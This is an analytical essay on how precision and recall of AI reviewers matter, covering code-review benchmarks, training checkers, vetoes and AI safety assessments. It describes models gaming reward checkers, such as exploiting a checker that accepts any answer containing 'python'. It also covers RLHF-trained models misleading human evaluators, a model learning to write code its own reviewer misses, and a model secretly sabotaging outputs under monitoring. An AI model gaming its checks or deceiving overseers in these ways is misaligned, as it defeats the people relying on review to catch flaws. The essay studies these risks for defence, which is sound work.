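Suppose that fixing a bug now saves 120 minutes of later work, checking a comment takes 15 minutes, and a false alarm does as much harm as losing another 30 minutes. A comment with an 80% chance of being correct is worth 96 − 15 − 6 = 75 minutes. With a 30% chance, it is worth 36 − 15 − 21 = 0, so the reviewer should not make comments that are less likely to be correct than this. A comment about a typo might save only 5 minutes, so it would be worth −10 minutes even if it were certain to be correct.

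The formula can justify posting a comment that is probably wrong. If a bug would waste 6,000 minutes, a comment with only a 5% chance of being correct is worth more than 250 minutes.

But a bug that the reviewer never flags does not affect the value of any comment. In the next example, the costs are the same as before, and two reviewers check code that contains ten bugs. Each correct comment identifies a different bug.

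| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | 2 | 8 |
| Chance that each comment is correct | 90% | 75% |
| Average value of a comment | 90 minutes | 67.5 minutes |
| Total value of the comments | 180 minutes | 540 minutes |
| Bugs found, on average | 1.8 | 6 |
| Later cost of the missed bugs | 984 minutes | 480 minutes |

A's comments are worth more on average, but B's are worth three times as much in total. If the code had contained 100 bugs instead of ten, each comment would have had the same value, but A's recall would have dropped from 18% to 1.8%.

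Adding up the values penalises a reviewer for withholding a worthwhile comment, but not for failing to suspect a bug, because in that case there is no comment to value.

The choice between A and B depends on how much damage a false alarm does. B raises two on average and A raises 0.2, so A would be better only if each false alarm caused more than 230 minutes of lost time. That is possible if false alarms make developers ignore later comments. Trębacz and colleagues do not estimate this loss. They call their balance between precision and recall an "opinionated guess" and let users change it through written instructions.

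### What OpenAI's figures measure

| Published result | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Authors changed the code after 52.7% of comments | How often people act on flagged issues |
| Over 80% of reactions to comments were positive | What people who reacted thought of flagged issues |
| The reviewer found a large share of known serious issues | Recall on issues that an earlier AI reviewer had flagged and people had confirmed |
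| Fewer merged changes later needed bug fixes | Bugs that someone noticed after the review |

The 52.7% and the 80% describe only the comments the reviewer made, not the bugs it missed. They are also only rough guides to precision, because an author may leave a real bug for later or make an unnecessary change to satisfy the reviewer, and most people may not react at all.

The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely by itself. Authors acted on 46% of these comments, compared with 53% of those on human-written code. These percentages do not show how many of the 64% without a comment contained a serious bug.

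To measure recall, OpenAI collected human-confirmed comments from an earlier AI reviewer and tested whether GPT-5.1-Codex found the same issues. Like other tests built from bugs that someone had already caught, this one probably overestimates recall, especially if the new model shares some of the earlier one's weaknesses.

Recall was consistently higher on human-written code than on code written by Codex. This could be because the known issues in the two sets differ in difficulty. It could also be because the same underlying model writes and reviews the code, and so may approve its own mistakes.

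Trębacz and colleagues also worry that the model might learn to write code that gets past its own reviews. They watch for this by comparing how often the reviewer raises useful issues in AI-written and human-written code, and report that the reviewer remains similarly effective on both. This comparison could miss the problem. If Codex learned to disguise one type of bug, the reviewer could still make useful comments about other types.

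Only one of these results, the report of fewer follow-up fixes, reflects bugs nobody had flagged, since developers should have fewer bugs to fix later if the reviewer misses fewer. But Trębacz and colleagues give no figure, time period or comparison group. Codex may have started writing better code, or developers may not have noticed the latest bugs yet. Even a real fall would show only that fewer bugs were getting through, not how many still were. If follow-up fixes fell from ten per 100 changes to eight, the reviewer might have prevented two, but eight bugs would still have reached users or other developers. The report is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer helps, and it does not estimate recall. A trial that turned the reviewer on for a random half of pull requests and counted later fixes in both halves would give much stronger evidence that it helps.

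### Accuracy claims for other code reviewers

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, which introduced its Code Review product in March 2026, also reports that engineers marked less than 1% of the product's findings as incorrect. Anthropic told VentureBeat that marking a finding incorrect meant actively closing the comment without fixing the issue. A false alarm that an engineer ignored would therefore not count. At launch, Anthropic had not published a test of the product against bugs that human experts had identified.

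Even precision can vary widely with how researchers measure it. Signal65's *Evaluating AI Code Review Tools* (2026) gives CodeRabbit's precision as 95.88% in a test on historical bugs. But *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) found that developers in real projects accepted only 36.4% of CodeRabbit's reviews and rejected 56.3%. Developers often rejected suggestions for not fitting the project's coding practices, so the rejected suggestions were not necessarily wrong.

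Several companies publish recall on known bugs. CodeRabbit tested its reviewer with different models, and Futurum's *GPT-6 Astra Sharpens Cross-File Bug Detection at a 2.5× Price* reports that the reviewer caught 61.3% of labelled bugs with GPT-6 Astra and 50.2% with Claude Opus 5. Tenki, which sells a competing reviewer, tested several products on 122 bugs. Half of Graphite's comments were correct, but it found only four of the bugs (3.3%). Tenki's own product found 68.9% of the bugs, and 29.9% of its comments were correct.

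Such comparisons need caution because the companies choose the bugs and the scoring rules. DeepSource's *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins* makes this criticism, although DeepSource is a vendor too.

In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) at the software company Nutanix traced 174 bugs in open-source projects to the pull requests that introduced them, then gave those pull requests to AI reviewers. Language models judged 78.0% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist useful, but the tool found only 8.1% of the known bugs. The best systems, which used the older models GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini, each found about a third. Their recall was almost equal, but GPT-5 mini's share of useful comments was 17 percentage points lower.

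In the same test, having a model criticise and revise its own review raised both recall and the share of useful comments for all four models.

*CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) included the OpenAI reviewer in a much larger comparison of how developers on the code-sharing site GitHub responded to AI reviews. It defined precision as the share of a tool's suggestions that developers acted on. To measure recall, it took the issues developers fixed after the review and calculated the share that the tool had flagged. The table shows some results for March and April 2026.

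| Reviewer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Cubic | 76.1% | 46.9% |
| Greptile | 72.8% | 37.4% |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 67.4% | 33.7% |
| Copilot | 60.9% | 33.8% |
| CodeRabbit | 55.4% | 49.9% |

Codex had higher precision than CodeRabbit but much lower recall. Cubic had the highest precision of the five products and the second-highest recall, so the products differ in more than how each company balanced precision against recall.

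These recall figures probably overstate the share of all bugs found. They exclude bugs that both the tool and the developer missed, and they include bugs that developers fixed only because the tool pointed them out, which mostly count as successes. But developers also fix trivial issues that a reviewer like Codex is meant to ignore, which lowers measured recall. That reduction may be small, because the tools' combined recall was 35.4% for low-severity issues and only 37.7% for critical ones.

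Zhang and colleagues also tested the tools on 50 pull requests for which experts had listed the issues. Tools with high precision on GitHub tended to have high precision here too (a correlation of 0.69 across 11 tools). The correlation for recall was 0.53, which could be due to chance with so few tools. Recall is harder to compare because it depends on which issues are on the list, and this list was incomplete, since each re-examination of the pull requests found more real issues. Two of the researchers work for companies whose tools were in the comparison.

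Some companies and researchers publish recall on sets of bugs that they established separately from the review being tested. The results range from 3% to almost 70%, depending on the product and the bugs, and none of the sets includes bugs that nobody has found.

### Why training needs the opposite balance

When OpenAI trains models to write code, it also uses automatic checks to decide which code to reward. Trębacz and colleagues want these checks to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if they raise more false alarms.

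A false alarm wastes much less human time in training, because no developer has to read each flag. If checking a flag took no time and a false alarm did only as much harm as losing 5 minutes, the formula would put the threshold for flagging at a 4% chance of a bug, instead of 30%. A missed bug also does more harm, because training then rewards the bug. Checks in training can also use extra information about the task, whereas a deployed reviewer often has to guess what the developer intended.

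In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), language models given one prompt accepted only 0.8% of the buggy programs in a set of benchmark tasks, but rejected 16% of the correct ones. If one program in ten had a bug, about 59% of the rejections would be wrong. Developers would probably switch off such a reviewer, but it might still be usable in a training process.

False alarms still do some harm in training. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model trained too hard to satisfy its checks may become overly cautious or write in a style that frustrates users. They therefore treat reviewing code in deployment and checking it in training as separate tasks.

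### Treating a clean review as a guarantee

Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk, because teams could treat a review without comments as proof that the code is safe. In the talk, Trębacz said that OpenAI was already starting to see people rely on the reviewer in this way. OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) recommends using the reviewer alongside human reviewers, not instead of them.

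High precision may make the problem worse, because developers who find that the reviewer's warnings are nearly always correct may assume that code without warnings has no errors.

For many changes, the AI review may be the last check. Zhang and colleagues found that more than half of 518,000 merged pull requests had no visible human activity after an AI tool reviewed them. Some developers may have read the code without leaving a comment, or reviewed it before the AI tool did.

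Developers are also unlikely to notice when the tools become less thorough. The tools' combined recall fell from 59.9% on the smallest pull requests to 26.0% on those of at least 1,000 lines, but their precision fell only from 66.9% to 56.7%. On the largest pull requests, most comments were still useful, but the tools missed about three quarters of the issues that developers went on to fix.

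## Why a veto over strong outputs depends on recall

OpenAI's code reviewer gives advice, and developers decide what to do with it. Under a veto, people use every output that the reviewer does not reject, including any with flaws it missed.

### What a veto lets through

Three quantities determine how safe the accepted outputs are. The share of all outputs that are seriously flawed is d, the reviewer's output-level recall is r, and the false-alarm rate f is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects. Flawed outputs that pass make up d(1 − r) of the total, and sound outputs that pass make up (1 − d)(1 − f). The share of passed outputs that are flawed is therefore

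d(1 − r) / [d(1 − r) + (1 − d)(1 − f)]

The formula uses output-level recall because a reviewer who finds one fatal flaw does not need to list the others. Precision affects the result only through f.

Suppose two reviewers each check the same 1,000 outputs, 100 of which are flawed. Reviewer A finds 27% of the flawed outputs, the same recall as the labellers who checked misleading summaries without help.

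| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 90% | 50% |
| Output-level recall | 27% | 90% |
| Flawed outputs rejected | 27 | 90 |
| Sound outputs rejected | 3 | 90 |
| Flawed outputs passed | 73 | 10 |
| All outputs passed | 970 | 820 |
| Share of passed outputs that are flawed | 7.5% | 1.2% |

Without a veto, 10% of the outputs in use would be flawed. A's veto lowers this only to 7.5%, even though A is nearly always right when it objects. Even if A raised no false alarms, 73 of the 973 outputs it passed would be flawed, which is still 7.5%.

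B's false alarms are a problem, and people may start to ignore a reviewer whose rejections are wrong half the time. But false alarms are easier to correct than A's misses. A second reviewer could recover most of the 90 sound outputs by rereading the 180 that B rejected, whereas they would have to reread 970 to find the 73 flawed outputs that A passed.

### Why recall can fall as outputs improve

A veto can miss as many flawed outputs from a strong AI system as from a weak one. The strong system produces fewer of them, which lowers d and should make the veto safer, but r can fall at the same time, as it did in the mathematics test by Zhou and colleagues. Suppose a weak model produces 300 flawed outputs per 1,000 and a strong one produces 120. At that test's recall rates of 68% for the weak model and 17% for the strong one, the veto would miss 96 of the weak model's flawed outputs and about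 100 of the strong model's.

Harder problems do not seem to explain the drop, since Zhou and colleagues found no clear relationship between how hard a problem was and how often checkers rejected wrong solutions to it. A better checker did not always help either, as GPT-4o had little advantage over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B in checking solutions from strong models.

Part of the drop in recall is harmless, because developers notice obvious errors first and train models not to make them. The errors that remain are mostly hard to spot, so recall falls even though no more flawed outputs get through.

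Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that training on reviewers' approval concentrates a model's errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. If a hidden flaw makes an answer look better, as an invented statistic can, training will favour the flaw.

The next table shows both effects in a hypothetical set of 1,000 outputs. The reviewer catches 90% of obvious flaws and 10% of hidden ones, and raises no false alarms.

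| | Before training | Obvious flaws reduced | Obvious flaws reduced, hidden flaws increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs with an obvious flaw | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| Outputs with a hidden flaw | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Outputs rejected | 74 | 11 | 15 |
| Output-level recall | 74% | 37% | 21% |
| Flawed outputs passed | 26 | 19 | 55 |
| Share of passed outputs that are flawed | 2.8% | 1.9% | 5.6% |

The developer sees only the number of rejections, which falls sharply in both cases. In one case the accepted outputs have become safer, and in the other they contain twice as many flaws as before.

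Whether a model learns to exploit a reviewer's misses depends on the kind of miss. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of errors in the automatic checks used to train language models. Random errors mostly slowed learning, but errors that a model could learn to trigger sometimes ruined it. In one experiment, the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and the trained model's accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after training with an accurate checker. A similar weakness that worked only half the time was not worth exploiting, and the model did not learn to use it. In another study, weak software tests accepted some wrong programs, but such programs did not become more common over 800 steps of training.

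A low miss rate at the start of training gives little protection against a high one later. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a checker accepted numerical answers that were close enough to the right one. A stricter version accepted near misses on one side only, which halved the range of wrong answers it accepted. Training with the stricter version gave worse results, apparently because it pushed the model towards consistently guessing too high or too low. By the end, both versions accepted nearly all of the trained model's wrong answers.

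Most of these weaknesses were crude, and a person would have noticed a model that kept writing "python". Developers can also look for them before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends giving a checker many deliberately altered wrong answers and fixing it wherever it accepts one that a stricter checker rejects.

Recall also needs to be measured again after training. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) points out that once training has removed one kind of failure, new outputs no longer show whether the checker can catch it. The failure could return when a developer changes the model or the tasks. With a collection of old failures and planted errors, the developer could test whether the checker can still catch it.

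### An experiment on human approval

The best-known evidence that training a model can lower people's recall comes from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained two small language models, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. The reward for answers came from a second model that predicted people's judgements, and the reward for programs came from two simple tests that imitated how people check code.

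The researchers then paid people to judge the answers, with more pay for correct judgements. Evaluators had three minutes for each question and ten for each program. The table shows how often they withheld approval from a wrong answer, calculated from the published approval rates.

| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 59.0% | 34.9% |
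| Questions, general reward model | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programs | 70.4% | 52.1% |

Evaluators approved more answers after training, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. They spent about as long on each answer as before, so they had not become lazier. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but afterward some wrong programs passed every test the evaluator tried. The code was also harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that evaluators usually looked for first.

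A later paper by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on how far this applies to ordinary training. It found that the training code had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, and that the reward model was not given the passage at all. The model being trained usually could not find the right answer, and the reward model could not recognise one, so the only way to earn a higher reward was to sound convincing.

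Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the two question-answering set-ups, using full passages and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer increased at the expense of accuracy. They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators. The programming experiment had milder problems of the same kind, with about a third of the tasks cut short. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the effect there.

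*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that such shortening is common in training software, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose because people with little time cannot check a long text either.

Everyone agrees that the evaluators approved more wrong answers after training, but there is disagreement about whether normal training would produce a model like this. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. Their results suggest that the incentive matters most when a model cannot get approval by being right. Gupta and Joshi found a similar pattern when models could tamper with their own checkers. The models succeeded most readily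 when they could get little reward without tampering. A model working at the limit of its ability is in a similar position, and its work is also likely to be the hardest for people to check.

### Leike's argument that precision matters more

In *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's alignment team, proposed building an AI system to do alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. People would evaluate the system's proposals and use the good ones. A commenter objected that rewarding a system for proposals that look promising to a reviewer also rewards it for fooling the reviewer.

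Leike replied that the plan could work if people never accepted bad proposals, even if they also rejected some good ones. He wrote that "precision matters much more than recall here", because computing power can make up for low recall. He used precision to mean the share of accepted proposals that are good, and recall to mean the share of good proposals that people accept. His claim does not contradict the example of reviewers A and B, because he was counting accepted proposals and that example counts flagged errors.

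| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision in rejecting flawed outputs | 90% | 50% |
| Recall of flawed outputs | 27% | 90% |
| Precision in accepting good outputs (Leike's sense) | 92.5% | 98.8% |
| Recall of good outputs (Leike's sense) | 99.7% | 90% |

Leike's argument therefore favours reviewer B. High precision in accepting good work requires high recall of bad work, unless very little of the work is bad to begin with.

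Difficult research may produce many flawed proposals. If 900 of 1,000 proposals were flawed, reviewer A would pass 657 of the flawed ones and nearly all of the 100 good ones. Reviewer B would pass 90 flawed proposals and 90 good ones, so half of the proposals it accepted would be flawed. For 95% of accepted proposals to be good, a reviewer that rejected 10% of good proposals, as B does, would need to reject about 99.5% of the flawed ones.

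Leike was right that computing power can make up for rejected good work. If a reviewer rejects half of the good proposals, the system can produce twice as many. But extra attempts do not make accepted work less likely to be flawed. If attempts are independent, the formula gives the probability that the first one to pass is flawed, however many were rejected before it.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested this with short programming tasks. Language models wrote programs until one passed the standard tests, and the researchers then checked with more thorough tests whether it worked. Programs that passed the standard tests were faulty more often when a weaker model had written them. Several weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited tries.

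More attempts can even make the accepted work worse, because models need the most attempts on the problems they are least able to solve. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and rejects 95% of wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are wrong will be about 5% on a problem the model solves half the time, and 83% on one it solves once in 100 attempts. When Stroebl and colleagues assigned a penalty to wrong programs that passed, the best number of attempts was often below ten. For some weak models, the best number was zero when the penalty for a wrong program exceeded the benefit of a right one.

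Leike himself doubted that people could reliably avoid accepting bad proposals without help, and had more hope for reviewers assisted by AI. Labellers with such help had 45% recall on misleading summaries. At that recall, 55 of the 100 flawed outputs in the example would still pass, instead of 73.

Another commenter pointed out that in mathematics and physics, recognising a good idea is much easier than coming up with one, and placed alignment somewhere between those fields and ones that depend on complicated judgement. A different commenter thought the objection applied only to systems trained on reviewers' verdicts. A system that imitated existing research would make the mistakes researchers already make, without learning which ones reviewers overlook. Its training would therefore not favour hidden flaws, but a reviewer with low recall would still miss most of the ordinary flaws.

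### Deciding about a model instead of an output

Low recall matters less when a reviewer has many chances to catch the same problem. Suppose the question is whether to keep using a model that secretly sabotages some of its work. One confirmed case would be enough to withdraw it. If a reviewer catches each sabotaged output with a probability of 27%, the chance of catching at least one in ten is

1 − (1 − 0.27)¹⁰ ≈ 0.96

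On average, 2.7 sabotaged outputs would pass before the first catch. That may be acceptable if each one does little damage.

The 96% figure depends on the reviewer's misses being independent. Suppose instead that 30% of sabotage is of kinds the reviewer catches 90% of the time, and the rest is of kinds the reviewer never catches. Average recall is still 27%. But if a model always uses the same method, the chance of catching it across ten sabotaged outputs is only about 30%, and a hundred outputs would barely raise it. Training on approval would lower that chance further if it favoured a method that reviewers miss.

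When sabotage is rare, false alarms can outnumber real catches. If a model sabotages one output in 1,000, a reviewer has to read about 10,000 outputs to see ten cases. Reviewer A wrongly rejects one sound output in 300, so A would raise about 33 false alarms and catch fewer than three real cases. A's precision would fall from 90% to under 8%, and someone would have to investigate every flag before withdrawing the model. Precision matters more here than in a veto over single outputs, because the decision to withdraw the model depends on the reviewer's flags.

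A single caught error also has to be good evidence that something is wrong with the model. Everyone expects a model to make honest mistakes, so finding one in a model whose outputs are flawed 10% of the time is no reason to withdraw it. Bowkis and colleagues are mainly concerned with honest mistakes. They argue that AI-written safety research could be dangerously wrong even if the AI systems that wrote it were not attempting sabotage.

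Such research would feed into a single decision, whether a new AI system is safe enough to deploy. A reviewer with a 27% chance of noticing a fatal flaw in the overall safety assessment has only one opportunity to catch it. The assessment may cite many studies, but these do not necessarily give the reviewer separate opportunities. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. If each paper had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of all ten being wrong would be negligible. That chance rises to 5% if the papers are wrong exactly when the shared theory is wrong.

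### Mistakes that people can correct later

A veto with low recall can be the better choice if using a flawed output does little harm. In the first example, reviewer B stops 63 more flawed outputs than A but also rejects 87 more sound ones. B is therefore better only if using a flawed output does at least 1.4 times as much harm as losing a sound one. That may not be true of a draft email that the user will read before sending.

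The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes a general version of this case in *Low stakes alignment*. A situation is low-stakes if a small number of decisions never matters much, and only the system's average behaviour over a long period is important. In such a situation, if the system behaves badly, its developers can collect new data and retrain it before anything irreversible happens.

Christiano expresses the goal as a limit on the total loss compared with a system that always does what people want. The loss should grow no faster than

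ρk√T

Here ρ is the largest loss a single decision can cause, k is the delay, measured in decisions, before the developers can train on new data, and T is the number of decisions. Quadrupling the number of decisions would double the limit on the total loss, so the limit on the average loss per decision would halve. Mathematicians can prove limits of this form for simple models. Christiano expects something similar for neural networks but has no proof.

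The argument assumes that the training signal scores each decision correctly, at least after the event. Even when stakes are low, someone must therefore catch each mistake eventually, though not necessarily before it does harm. Users often notice when a program crashes, so they can catch some of the mistakes that a code reviewer with low recall misses. If nobody ever notices a mistake, retraining cannot correct it and may reward it. Christiano acknowledges that low-stakes decisions can be dangerous for this reason. A situation could deteriorate through thousands of small steps that people do not understand, even if no single step does much damage.

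Later correction can work well when mistakes are survivable, as it has in science. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed light travelled through an invisible substance, the aether. They gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of relativity in 1905. Agreement among physicists had not exposed the error, but nothing terrible happened while they waited for better evidence.

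Suppose the safety assessment of a dangerous AI system contains one fatal flaw. Reviewer A would approve the assessment 73% of the time and reviewer B 10% of the time. Improving A's precision would not change the 73%. If the developer deployed the system because of the mistaken assessment and learned of the flaw only from the system's behaviour, it might be too late to withdraw the system.
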